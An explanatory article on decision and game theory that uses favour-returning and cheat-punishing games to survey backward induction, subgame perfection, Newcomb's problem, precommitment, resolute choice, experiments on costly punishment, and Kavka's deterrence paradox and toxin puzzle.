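# Cooperating with agents you can predict and punishing agents that have already acted, in decision theory

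## Two games in which the last move is a pure cost

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Game theory covers cases in which the result also depends on what other agents choose. Both fields have long had trouble with acts that fall due only after the other side has moved. A person may do well if others expect her to return favours and to punish anyone who cheats her. But she has to return a favour only after she has received it, and she can punish a cheat only after she has been cheated. Either act then leaves her worse off and can't change how the other person has already behaved.

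David Hume described the case of favours in 1740, in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*. One neighbour's corn is ripe today and the other's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by working the two fields together. But the neighbour who got help today would have no selfish reason to return it tomorrow, so the other, knowing this, stays at home. Both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

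In the punishment game, a customer must decide whether to sue a builder who has padded the final bill. Suing would cost the customer more in fees and lost days than a judge would award, so the customer pays the bill. The builder padded it because he expected the customer to make this comparison. He would have sent an honest bill if he had expected a lawsuit regardless of the cost.

Philosophers, economists and decision theorists still disagree about whether a rational person should return the help or punish the cheat, and about whether the answer must be the same in both cases.

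### The payoffs, and how to solve the games backwards

Two small games keep only the structure of these stories. In the returned-help game, the first player chooses whether to help the second. If he does, she chooses whether to return the help. In the cheating game, the first player either deals honestly or cheats. If he cheats, the second player chooses whether to punish him.

| Game | Outcome | First player | Second player |
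|---|---|---|---|
| Returned-help game | No help | 1 | 1 |
| | Help returned | 2 | 2 |
| | Help not returned | 0 | 3 |
| Cheating game | Honest dealing | 2 | 2 |
| | Cheating let pass | 3 | 1 |
| | Cheating punished | 0 | 0 |

The numbers cover everything a player cares about in an outcome, including the pleasure people take in repaying kindness and sometimes in revenge, on a scale that allows averaging by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes the usual modern convention, on which "utility" means whatever an agent's behaviour consistently tends to promote. A second player who enjoyed revenge enough would therefore get more than 1 from punishing, and there would be no puzzle about why she punishes.

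The standard way to solve such games is backward induction, for which Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, repeats the textbook slogan "Look ahead and reason back." One starts by working out what a player who wants the highest payoff would do at the last choice, then moves to the choice before it, taking the later choice as given.

In the returned-help game, the second player chooses last, after she has received help. She gets 2 if she returns it and 3 if she does not, so she does not. The first player can predict this, so he knows he will get 0 if he helps and 1 if he does not, and he does not help. Each player ends with 1, although each would have got 2 if he had helped and she had returned the help.

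In the cheating game, she again moves last, after he has cheated. Punishing him gives her 0 and letting it pass gives her 1, so she lets it pass. Cheating therefore gives him 3 and dealing honestly gives him 2, so he cheats, and she ends with 1.

The second player gets 1 in both games. In each, she declines to make a move that would lower her payoff by 1 when her turn comes, from 3 to 2 in one game and from 1 to 0 in the other. But if the first player had reliably predicted that she would make that move, he would have acted differently and she would have ended up with 2, a gain of 1.

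Even if he is unsure what she will do, helping gives him a higher expected payoff than not helping when he puts the chance that she will return the help above one half. Dealing honestly has the higher expected payoff when he puts the chance of punishment for cheating above one third. Being able to count on her to return help raises his payoff from 1 to 2, while being able to count on her to punish lowers it from 3 to 2 and raises hers by the same amount.

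Talking beforehand does not help by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two arrested robbers each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither confessed than if both did. In this version, they agree to stay silent, and the second decides after seeing what the first has done. If the first keeps the agreement, the second gets 3 by keeping it too or 4 by breaking it, so she breaks it. The first foresees this and confesses. Game theorists call such promises "cheap talk", since nothing enforces them and they leave the payoffs unchanged.

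### Paying in the outcome one wanted, or in the one one feared

In both games, the last move is irrational for the same reason, and the second player would be better off if the first player predicted that she would make it. The games differ in when she has to make that move.

A policy is a full plan for what to do after every possible observation. The second player in the returned-help game might adopt the policy of returning any help she receives, hoping that the first player will predict this and help her. If the first player does, she has to return the help, which lowers her payoff in the very outcome she adopted the policy to bring about. She still ends up with 2, which is more than the 1 she would have had without the policy.

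A policy of punishing cheats works differently. She adopts it in the hope that he will forecast punishment and deal honestly. If he does, she has nothing to punish and loses nothing. She has to punish him only if the policy fails and he cheats anyway. She then ends up with 0, which is less than the 1 she would have had if she were someone who lets cheating pass.

Before the game begins, a policy of punishing cheats seems to require less sacrifice than a policy of returning favours. If the first policy works, the second player never has to punish anyone, but if the other works, she has a favour to return every time. The comparison reverses once she has to act, because a player who has been helped can see that her policy worked, while one who has been cheated can see that hers failed, at least this time. The first player may have misjudged her, made no prediction, or predicted correctly and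 not cared. An argument for returning a favour might not also justify punishing a cheat, and most of the disagreement between the theories of rational choice discussed below is about whether it does.

### Equilibrium

Game theory has its own way of separating the two cases. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. ("Strategy" is the game theorist's word for a policy.)

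The cooperative plan in the returned-help game, where the first player helps and the second returns help, fails this test. If the first player helps, the second gets 3 by keeping the benefit but only 2 by returning help. In every Nash equilibrium of this game, the first player refuses to help.

The cheating game has a Nash equilibrium in which the first player never cheats, the second always punishes cheating, and both get 2. If he switches to cheating, he gets 0 instead of 2. If she switches to letting cheating pass, her payoff stays the same, because he isn't cheating and she never has to act. There is another Nash equilibrium in which he cheats and she lets it pass. By this standard, punishing cheating does better than returning favours, because in the first equilibrium the punisher never has to carry out her plan.

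Economists met the same pattern in the study of monopoly. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) analyse a game in which a firm decides whether to enter a market and a monopolist can respond by fighting or giving way. The payoffs rank in the same order as in the cheating game, with entry in place of cheating. In one equilibrium, the newcomer stays out for fear of a fight. The plan to fight costs the monopolist nothing as long as no one enters, but once someone has entered, fighting would be irrational. Kreps and Wilson therefore consider this equilibrium less plausible than the one in which the newcomer enters and the monopolist gives way. Rasmusen gives figures for a similar case, in which an incumbent earns 300 if the newcomer stays out, 50 if the two firms share the market and 0 in a price war. The newcomer gets 40 from sharing and loses 10 in a war. Once the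 newcomer has entered, fighting would cost the incumbent the 50 it could earn by sharing.

Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats. A subgame is what remains of a game from some point onward, where the player about to move knows everything that has happened so far. A set of strategies is subgame-perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium of every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The cheating game has two subgames, the whole game and the part that begins once the first player has cheated. In the second, the only choice is between punishing, which gives the second player 0, and letting it pass, which gives 1. "Never cheat, always punish" is therefore not subgame-perfect, and the only set of strategies that is, "cheat, let it pass", is the one backward induction gave.

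Rasmusen offers a second argument for the stricter concept that doesn't rely on rethinking. Suppose the first player means to be honest but cheats by mistake one time in a hundred. Punishing then lowers the second player's average payoff by 0.01 compared with letting the mistakes pass. She would do better to switch however small the chance of a mistake.

That calculation holds the first player's conduct fixed while she changes hers. If he can forecast the switch, he will stop being honest, and her average payoff will fall from 1.98 to 1. Once one player can predict another, it is disputed whether she may hold his conduct fixed. The main argument for subgame perfection has a similar gap. Rasmusen writes that the player who moves second should be allowed, and in fact required, to rethink after the first has moved. That requirement would not apply to a player who could bind herself in advance,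 or to one who followed a theory of rationality on which rethinking at that point is a mistake. Updateless decision theory is such a theory, and so is timeless decision theory in some cases.

### Why one round only

In everyday life, people usually return favours and punish cheats because they expect to deal with the same people again, or with others who have heard how they behaved. Hume himself thought that the neighbour returns my service because he expects another like it, and that a person who breaks a promise must expect never to be trusted again.

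The answer works if the game is repeated enough. Suppose the second player meets first players round after round with no known end, and that they take a single failure to return help, or to punish, as proof that she will always fail. Returning help loses her 1 today but gets her 2 instead of 1 in every later round, and the same is true of punishing. Either act is worth the immediate loss if she values a payoff next round at least half as much as the same payoff now. *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) sets out the general result, known as the folk theorem, that if players are patient enough and the game has no foreseeable last round, almost any pattern of behaviour can be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. This includes endless mutual harm as well as endless cooperation.

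A known last round changes this, at least in theory. Rasmusen imagines a chain store with branches in 20 towns that faces a possible competitor in each town in turn. In the twentieth town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it gives way. Everyone knows this, so fighting in the nineteenth would deter no one either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Reinhard Selten, the economist who devised the example, called the gap between this argument and plausible play "disturbing" in *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten 1974). He thought that explaining human conduct would require a theory of limited rationality.

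Kreps and Wilson found that much of the gap closes if competitors think there is a small chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting. In their worked example, this chance is one in ten, and a competitor gains one half from unopposed entry and loses one half in a fight. With those numbers, competitors stay out until only three markets remain. Even a monopolist that dislikes fighting would fight an early entrant, because giving way would reveal its preferences to the remaining competitors.

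These results probably explain a good deal of actual gratitude and revenge. In them, the last move has a benefit, because a fight in the first town prevents fights in later ones. The puzzle is about gratitude and revenge that bring no such benefit. The two games here therefore each have one round and no audience, and nothing afterwards depends on what the second player did.

### Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker

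If future dealings can't give a player a reason to make the last move, the only possible reason left is the other player's forecast. Decision theorists have debated whether forecasts can give such reasons mainly through an example that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. It involves a predictor, a player who forecasts with a stated accuracy what another player will do and acts on the forecast. The predictor has set out two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000. The opaque one holds $1,000,000 if he forecast that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing if he forecast that she would take both. He has already made his forecast and filled the boxes accordingly. Should she take only the opaque box, or both?

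Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Her choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes gives her $1,000 more whatever it contains, so she should take both. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Taking one box is evidence that the opaque box contains the money. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, her expected payoff is $990,000 if she takes one box and $11,000 if she takes both, so she should take one. With these sums, EDT favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent.

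In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39 per cent favoured taking two boxes and 31 per cent favoured taking one. The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, defenders of CDT reply that the problem happens to reward irrationality. Some concede that it may be rational, before the forecast, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is itself irrational.

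The same issue arises closer to ordinary life in a story named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, which *Parfit's Hitchhiker* tells roughly as follows. A traveller is dying in the desert when a driver stops. He is interested only in his own gain and asks whether she will give him $100 from a cash machine once they reach town. She would like to say yes and mean it, but she realises that once in town she will have no motive to pay. She says yes anyway, but he sees that she is lying and drives off.

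This is the returned-help game with the driver as first player and the traveller as second. The driver prefers a paid trip to no trip, and no trip to an unpaid one. The traveller prefers a free rescue to a paid one, and a paid one to death. The stakes are more lopsided than in the table above. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) values the risk of dying at a loss of $1,000,000, ten thousand times the fee. In Adams's (1989) summary, Parfit concluded from such cases that a theory on which people should pursue only their own interest can be indirectly self-defeating, because people are often worse off if they are disposed never to deny themselves anything.

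At the cash machine, the hitchhiker already knows that the driver brought her to town, whereas Newcomb's chooser cannot see into the opaque box, and this difference matters for both games. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, instead compare her with someone facing a variant in which both boxes are transparent, and argue that taking one box there is exactly equivalent to paying the driver. They note that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. They suggest that these philosophers are responding to how the stories are presented, because the visible money stands out in one and the thought of dying in the desert stands out in the other, which also has moral overtones.

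Under EDT, the traveller has no reason to cooperate once she knows she is safe in town. Paying no longer gives her evidence about whether the driver will stop, and it would leave her $100 poorer, so EDT recommends keeping the money, as CDT does. Similarly, once the second player in the cheating game knows that the first player has cheated, punishing him neither causes him to have been honest nor gives her any evidence that he was, so both theories recommend not punishing him.

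## Committing oneself before the other side acts

The driver would take the hitchhiker to town if she could sign an enforceable contract at the roadside. Causal decision theorists do not object to her signing, because the signature comes before the driver decides and helps to cause the rescue. Signing is a form of precommitment, the least disputed solution to both games. To precommit is to fix one's later choice in advance, either with an outside device or by a resolution one will keep.

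Suppose the second player deposits money with a lawyer, who will give it away unless she makes her announced final move. In the returned-help game, keeping the benefit now gives her 3 minus the deposit, while returning the help gives her 2. In the cheating game, letting a cheat pass gives her 1 minus the deposit, while punishing gives her 0. In both games, any deposit worth more than 1 makes the announced move her best choice when her turn comes. If the first player knows about the deposit, he can predict her move. Helping will now give him 2 instead of 0, so he helps. Cheating will give him 0 instead of 3, so he deals honestly. She ends with 2 in either game and gets her deposit back.

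The economist Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so merely declaring a limit of $16,000 achieves nothing. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price he would gain less than $4,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would walk away. Once the seller has seen the bet, he can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

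### Threats and promises

Some threats only give information, as when a country that would fight any invader says so. The threat in the cheating game is different, because the second player has no incentive to punish the first player before or after he cheats. Schelling points out that she may still have an incentive to commit herself to punishing him, and that the more certain the punishment is, the less likely she is to have to inflict it. Schelling thinks a threat can be too large only if its size makes it hard to believe, because she never has to carry out a threat that works. In the cheating game, a punishment that left the first player with −3 instead of 0 would lower the chance of punishment needed to keep him honest from one third to one sixth.

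Schelling says people need promises whenever an agreement leaves one side with an incentive to cheat. His example is a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but would have no reason to keep quiet once free. This is the returned-help game again, and it may end badly for both because the prisoner cannot make the promise binding. Schelling suggests that the prisoner might commit a crime in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose it if the prisoner talked.

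Promises and threats also differ in who would like to cancel them. Once the first player has helped, he wants her to keep her promise, and only she would gain from dropping it. She can therefore make the promise to him, as in an ordinary contract, and rely on him to enforce it. This is why Schelling treats the ability to be sued as a valuable right for a corporation, because nobody would lend it money otherwise. Once the first player has cheated, both players prefer the payoffs (3,1) to (0,0), so both would gain if she dropped the punishment. A threat that he could cancel would therefore be worthless, and she has to give the commitment to a third party or to something that cannot negotiate.

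### What a commitment needs

The lawyer's deposit works only if she makes it before the first player acts, he knows about it, and it is still in force when her turn comes.

A commitment device can fail. In Schelling's house example, the seller can visit the third party and offer him a small sum to cancel the bet, and he has reason to accept because he will get nothing if the house sells for $16,000. The buyer is then free to pay more, and the bargaining starts again. The buyer could protect himself by betting with more people than the seller can visit. Vague wording has a similar effect. If the second player threatens to punish "unreasonable" bills, the builder will expect her to decide later that his bill was reasonable. In either game, a first player who expects the second to escape her commitment acts as if she had never made it, and she ends with 1.

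Secrecy does more damage to a threat than to a promise. If the first player does not know that the second has committed herself to returning help, he withholds it, so she has nothing to return and gets 1, as she would have without the commitment. If he does not know that she has committed herself to punishing him for cheating, he cheats, and she has to punish him, which lowers her payoff from 1 to 0. Schelling notes that people can protect themselves from a threat by making sure it cannot reach them, as when a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he can never find at home.

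A late commitment is no better, because once he has cheated there is nothing left to deter, and she can only lose 1 by binding herself to punish. Schelling therefore says that the best defence against a threat is to do the forbidden thing before anyone makes the threat. If both sides can bind themselves, each has a reason to do so first, and they may end up bound to incompatible demands.

Few real commitment devices are as straightforward as a deposit with a lawyer, and Schelling found it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves. Many of the devices they use rely on reputation. The customer with the padded bill could not convincingly threaten to sue, but an insurance company in a similar dispute can, because giving in would weaken its position in later claims. Someone without a reputation to protect might hand the case to an agent who earns a fee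 for suing and bears none of the costs.

When neither method is available, the parties can sometimes split one large exchange into many small ones. In Schelling's example, two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives first risks the whole sum. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one instalment, and each has a reason to keep going. This turns a single round into a repeated game, so it does not help in the one-round games discussed here.

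### McClennen's game and the price of a device

Commitment devices usually require giving something up. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) discusses a game by the philosopher Edward McClennen in which using one lowers a player's payoff. Row moves first, then Column. Each cell lists Row's payoff first, and the names of the moves have no special meaning.

| | Column plays No-U | Column plays U |
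|---|---|---|
| Row plays No-D | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays D | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever Row does, Column gets 1 more by playing U. Row foresees this and plays D, which gives him 2 instead of 1. Both end up with 2, although No-D followed by No-U would have given Row 4 and Column 3. The game resembles the returned-help game, except that Column also has a choice when Row has not cooperated. Unlike a player in the prisoner's dilemma, Row does not want to exploit a cooperative partner. If he could count on No-U, he would play No-D and get 4 instead of 3. McClennen concludes that Column's own habit of maximising causes Column's problem.

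Suppose Column can buy a device that prevents her from playing U, and that its cost lowers her payoff from 3 to 2.8. She should buy it, because without it she gets 2. But if Row doesn't know about the device, he plays D and she can only play No-U. She then gets 1, her worst payoff in the table, or 0.8 after paying for the device. Yudkowsky notes that she would be wiser to bind herself to No-U only if Row plays No-D. That gives Row a stronger reason to cooperate, since D would now bring him 2 instead of 3, and it leaves her free to play U if he plays D without knowing about her commitment. Schelling makes a similar point about deterrence, which requires a commitment to respond in a certain way to what the other side does, rather than a commitment to one fixed act.

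McClennen thought that a rational Column should be able to save the 0.2. His *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993) describes three ways to handle a plan that one will later be tempted to abandon. A myopic chooser adopts the plan without asking whether she will keep to it. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want later and plans around it, if necessary by binding herself, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and then carries it out because it is her plan, with nothing binding her to it.

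In an example of McClennen's, player A moves first and last, and B moves in between. If both cooperate throughout, each gets 4. But A could instead use her last move to get 5 and leave B with 1, so B will cooperate only if he trusts her not to do that. A sophisticated A pays an agent to make the last move for her, and after the fee each player gets 3. If A is resolute and B knows it, they don't need the agent and get 4 each.

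The standard objection is that no such plan is available to a rational A, because at the last move she will prefer 5 to 4. McClennen traces this objection to a principle he calls separability, which requires a person to choose at each later stage of a plan as she would if she faced the same options with no history behind them. Backward induction depends on this principle. Defenders of separability reject myopic choice because sophisticated choosers do better. McClennen argues that, by the same test, resolute choosers do better still, since they save the fee and keep their freedom of action. In his view, the only obstacle to A's plan is her own disposition, which she has a reason to change.

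This shows that A would gain by being resolute. A defender of separability can grant that and still deny that carrying out the plan is rational when the last move comes, just as some causal decision theorists praise the disposition to take one box but condemn the act. McClennen also limits his claim to cases where events turn out as the resolute chooser expected, and new information can release her from her plan. A player who resolves to return help, and then receives it, is in the situation she planned for. But if she resolves to punish cheats, expecting this to keep people honest, and then meets a cheat, events have not turned out as she expected. Gauthier changed his mind about whether she should still punish him.

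Yudkowsky sets out a further reply that causal decision theorists can make. Ulysses expects his preferences to change when he hears the Sirens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a more ordinary case, in which someone who intends to save for retirement prefers to spend the money whenever a chance to save arises. Column, by contrast, prefers 4 to 3 both before and during the game, and she pays for the device only to influence Row. A private resolution would be enough for Ulysses if he could keep it, but it would not help Column unless Row could detect it.

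### When a device is unnecessary

Newcomb's predictor forecasts the choices of people who have not yet made up their minds as accurately as those of people who have bound themselves. Yudkowsky argues that in such a case paying for a device to bind oneself is a waste of money. He calls a problem time-invariant if a person who takes a given act at a given time gets the same outcome no matter when she decided on it. Newcomb's problem meets this condition, but McClennen's game may not, since we are not told that Row can predict what an uncommitted Column will do.

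A causal decision theorist who learns about the boxes before the predictor makes its forecast would pay to commit himself to taking only one. If the predictor never errs, he should be willing to pay up to $999,000, because he would then receive $1,000,000 instead of the $1,000 he would get by taking both. Someone who simply takes one box when the time comes gets the same $1,000,000 and pays nothing. Yudkowsky thinks this suggests that causal decision theory is dynamically inconsistent, because its followers want to commit to one act in advance but prefer another at the time, even though each act has the same outcome whenever they choose it.

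The causal decision theorist can answer that it is consistent to judge the two decisions differently, because they have different effects. A person who commits before the forecast causes the predictor to fill the box, while a person who decides afterwards receives the money without having caused it to be there.

Yudkowsky replies with a case in which evidential decision theory faces the same charge. An experimenter gives people one of two sodas at random. The first produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the second an unconscious desire for vanilla. Only those who drink the first soda will receive $1,000,000, but anyone who eats vanilla receives an extra $1,000. For each flavour, 90 per cent of the people who chose it in the past had drunk the soda that produces a desire for it.

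After drinking, an evidential decision theorist chooses chocolate, which has an expected payoff of $900,000 against $101,000 for vanilla. Before drinking, she would rather commit to vanilla. A decision made that early is no evidence about which soda she will get, so vanilla is worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000. She could defend herself by saying that her decision provides different evidence at the two times. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who rejects this defence because the money is the same either way should also reject the causal decision theorist's defence that a decision has different effects at different times.

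The parallel is not decisive, because causal decision theorists count an act's effects, but not the news it brings, as reasons for acting. They can therefore reject her defence and keep their own. Yudkowsky acknowledges at this point in the paper that he has not yet justified judging decisions by their outcomes alone.

His argument gives a way to calculate what a device is worth in the two games. Suppose the first player can predict with 90 per cent accuracy whether the second player will make the last move without a device, and acts on his prediction. Suppose too that a device would remove all doubt. In the returned-help game, a second player who would return help gets 2 if he predicts her move correctly and 1 if he does not, an average of 1.9. A device that guarantees her 2 is therefore worth at most 0.1 to her. In the cheating game, a second player who would punish gets 2 if he predicts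 her move correctly and 0 if he does not, an average of 1.8, so the device is worth up to 0.2. Both values fall to zero as his accuracy approaches 100 per cent. The calculation assumes that she will make the last move without a device, and the theories disagree about whether a rational player would do so.

### Anger and gratitude as commitments

People's emotions may already work as commitment devices. The economist Jack Hirshleifer proposed in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) that emotions can make threats and promises believable, and the economist Robert Frank developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Collins gives a short version in *Emotions*. Guilt can restrain a person who would gain by cheating, so others can trust her. Anger can make her punish cheaters even when doing so leaves her worse off, so others are less likely to cheat her.

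Strong feelings work like the deposit. If the guilt of keeping a benefit would outweigh 1 unit of payoff, the second player returns the help. If punishing a cheat would give her more than 1 unit of satisfaction, she punishes him. She has these dispositions before the game starts and cannot easily switch them off. It is less certain that others can see them. A calm person might pretend to be vengeful, though Schelling thought people who really were vengeful would find the pretence easiest. Frank's argument depends on emotions being hard to fake.

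The proposal mostly changes the problem rather than solving it. The payoffs in the two games already include any pleasure in revenge, so a second player who enjoys revenge enough is no longer playing the cheating game, and punishing is rational for her on any theory of rational choice. Emotions may explain how people come to return favours and punish cheats, but not what a player should do if her payoffs really are those in the table.

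In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), Frank, Gilovich and Regan tested whether strangers can read each other well enough for such commitments to matter. Participants talked in groups of three for half an hour. Each then played a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, choosing in private and predicting what the others would do. About 74 per cent of choices were cooperative. Predictions of cooperation were right 81 per cent of the time. Predictions of defection were right 57 per cent of the time, compared with the 26 per cent expected from random guessing.

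Even this modest accuracy could change what a first player should do. If the rates from the experiment carried over to the returned-help game, a first player who could not tell people apart would help everyone, because the chance of a return would be well above the one half he needs. After half an hour's conversation, he would get about 1.61 on average by helping someone he expected to cooperate, about 0.86 by helping someone he expected to defect, and 1 by not helping, so he should help only those he expected to cooperate. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) also found predictions better than chance when people knew during the conversation which game they were about to play. Neither result shows that people were reading emotions, since they may have relied on what the others said. The experiments also tested only predictions of cooperation, so they do not show that people can tell who would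 punish a cheat.

### Experiments on punishment

There is good evidence that people punish at a cost to themselves even when they will never meet the offender again. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, Fehr and Gächter (2002) put 240 students into groups of four and gave each 20 units of money per round. Every unit a student put into a common project paid 0.4 to each member, so it earned the group 1.6 but cost the contributor a net 0.6. In one half of the experiment, students could then pay 1 unit to take 3 from another member. The groups changed every round, and no two students met twice. Over six rounds, 84 per cent of the students punished someone at least once. In about three quarters of the punishments, someone who had contributed more than average punished someone who had contributed below average. Battigalli (2025), in *Threats and Anger*, lists this among the experiments in which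 people who reported more anger also punished more.

These students might still have hoped to teach the offender to treat his next group better. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) removed that possibility by letting people pay to reduce an offender's earnings without the offender ever learning of the punishment. Both victims and uninvolved observers often paid. Hidden punishment cannot deter the person who suffers it, so at least some people want to harm an offender for its own sake. This motive does not make punishment rational for people who lack it, and those who have it may be better off without it.

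Anger may also depend on what a person expected. *Frustration, aggression, and anger in leader-follower games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith, 2019) models this formally, and *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) extends the model to cover messages. In the extended model, a player's frustration is the payoff she expected minus the best payoff she can still get, or zero if she can still get at least what she expected. She values an outcome at her own money minus the product of θ, her frustration and the other player's money, where θ measures how readily she takes out frustration on others.

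Suppose the payoffs in the cheating game are sums of money. If the second player expects the first to deal honestly, she expects to get 2. After he cheats, she can get at most 1, so her frustration is 1. Letting it pass is then worth 1 − 3θ to her and punishing is worth 0, so she punishes if θ is greater than one third. If she expects him to cheat, she expects 1 and can still get it, so she feels no frustration and lets it pass. Either expectation can therefore be self-fulfilling, and a threat can move the players from expecting cheating to expecting honesty. If he believes her threat, and she believes that he does, she comes to expect honesty, and cheating would then make her angry enough to carry out the threat.

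Dufwenberg and colleagues tested the model with 294 participants, who played 20 rounds with changing partners. In one version of the game, the first mover could share, leaving himself $7 and the second mover $13, or grab, leaving himself $17 and the second mover $3. The second mover could then punish a grab by reducing both payoffs to zero. In half of the sessions, second movers could send a non-binding written message. First movers shared 58 per cent of the time in those sessions and 41 per cent in the others. In the simpler of the two games, first movers shared 66 per cent of the time after a threat and 46 per cent after any other message. After a grab, second movers punished the first mover 43 per cent of the time if they had threatened to and 18 per cent if they had sent some other message.

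The last comparison probably overstates the effect of threats, because second movers chose whether to threaten, and those who threatened more often also described themselves as more willing to punish unfair treatment. Across all games, second movers punished 30 per cent of grabs, with or without messages. The players' expectations are better evidence for the model. First movers expected more punishment after reading a threat, and second movers expected more sharing after sending one.

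First movers also seem to have given in to threats more often than was in their financial interest. Sharing earned a first mover more than grabbing only if the chance of punishment was above a threshold, which ranged from 53 to 67 per cent depending on the version. Second movers carried out fewer than half of the threats that first movers defied. Many first movers therefore gave up money by giving in, unless second movers would have been more likely to carry out the threats that succeeded.

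Visible commitments change the other side's best reply, but people do not always find that reply, even when punishment is certain. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026), participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a computer that they knew would cooperate until they first defected and then defect for the rest of the game. Only 1 to 3 per cent of them always played as rational choice theory predicts.

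A readiness to punish does not necessarily benefit the person who has it. In *Winners Don't Punish* (Dreber et al., 2008), 104 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, some with an option to pay 1 unit to take 4 from the other player. The option increased cooperation but did not raise average earnings, because punishment used up the gains. The people who punished most tended to earn least, but this does not prove that punishing made them poorer, since a player who meets many defectors will earn less and also have more occasion to punish.

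Punishment can also provoke retaliation. Hopfensitz and Reuben, in *The Importance of Emotions for the Effectiveness of Social Punishment*, found that anger led people to strike back at their punishers, and that punishment deterred effectively only when offenders also felt emotions such as guilt. According to Masclet, Noussair and Villeval (2013), earlier work shows that punishment lowers total welfare in the short run but raises it if the interaction lasts long enough. If the cheating game is played only once, the second player has no later rounds in which to recover the cost of punishing.

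## Gauthier's two answers on carrying out a threat

Suppose the second player in the cheating game has no lawyer to hold a deposit, no reputation to protect and no anger to drive her. She can only decide in advance to punish a cheat, and hope the first player can tell that she means it. During the Cold War, philosophers debated whether a rational person could do this. One of them, David Gauthier, argued in 1984 that if it is rational to form an intention to retaliate, it is also rational to retaliate when deterrence fails. Ten years later he withdrew the argument and proposed a test by which a rational person returns favours but does not normally carry out a threat that has failed.

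### The paradox of deterrence

*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 1978) describes a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to strike back. It cannot bluff, because its rival would probably find out through spies or leaks. If the rival attacked anyway, striking back would punish the guilty leaders, but it would also kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to end human life. The country therefore has a very strong reason to form the intention and a conclusive reason not to act on it.

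Kavka is mainly interested in morality. Most people accept that it is wrong to intend what one knows it would be wrong to do. Kavka thinks this principle fails for deterrent intentions because they have "autonomous effects", which do not depend on the agent ever doing what she intends. An ordinary intention matters mostly because it leads to an act, but a deterrent intention that works removes the occasion for the act, and someone can want to have it without wanting to carry it out.

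Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, distinguishes this moral paradox from a paradox about rationality, in which forming an intention serves a person's ends but fulfilling it would not. Only the paradox about rationality arises in the cheating game, where intending to punish can raise the second player's payoff from 1 to 2, but punishing lowers it from 1 to 0. Lewis also stresses that the paradox requires special circumstances. It does not arise if a bluff would work, if mere uncertainty about her response would deter the first player, or if punishing him would do some good. Lewis thought the paradox had nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence that the United States actually practised.

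Even if the intention to retaliate would help her, she may be unable to form it. Kavka argues that a fully rational and moral person could not. She could promise herself that she would retaliate, but a rational intention has to rest on her view of the reasons for and against retaliating, and she thinks the reasons against it are stronger. Kavka describes a deliberately formed intention as the end of one action, forming it, and the beginning of another, carrying it out. The reasons for the two actions usually agree, but they can conflict, for example when a small country would deter an invasion by being ready to fight a suicidal war.

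Kavka concludes that such a person would first have to change her values, perhaps through re-education that made her prefer revenge to the lives of innocent people. Strategists had already considered handing the decision to a machine, or to someone known to be vengeful. Kavka points out that one's own future self could serve the same purpose. He calls this self-corruption and thinks it could be the right thing to do.

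### The toxin puzzle

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, retells a puzzle that Kavka published in 1983. A wealthy scholar will put a million dollars in a woman's bank account at midnight if he believes at that moment that she intends to drink a glass of toxin at eight the next morning. Whether she then drinks it makes no difference to the money. The toxin would make her miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at judging people's intentions, so she has little hope of fooling him.

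If she sincerely intended at midnight to drink the toxin and changed her mind at seven, she would keep both the million and her health. In this respect the scholar differs from Newcomb's predictor, who forecasts the choice itself. Someone who intends to take one box but then takes both should expect that an accurate predictor left the opaque box empty.

Kavka thinks it would be irrational for the agent to drink the toxin, because by morning drinking can only make her ill. If she knows this at midnight, and knows that she is rational, she cannot sincerely intend to drink, so she does not get the million.

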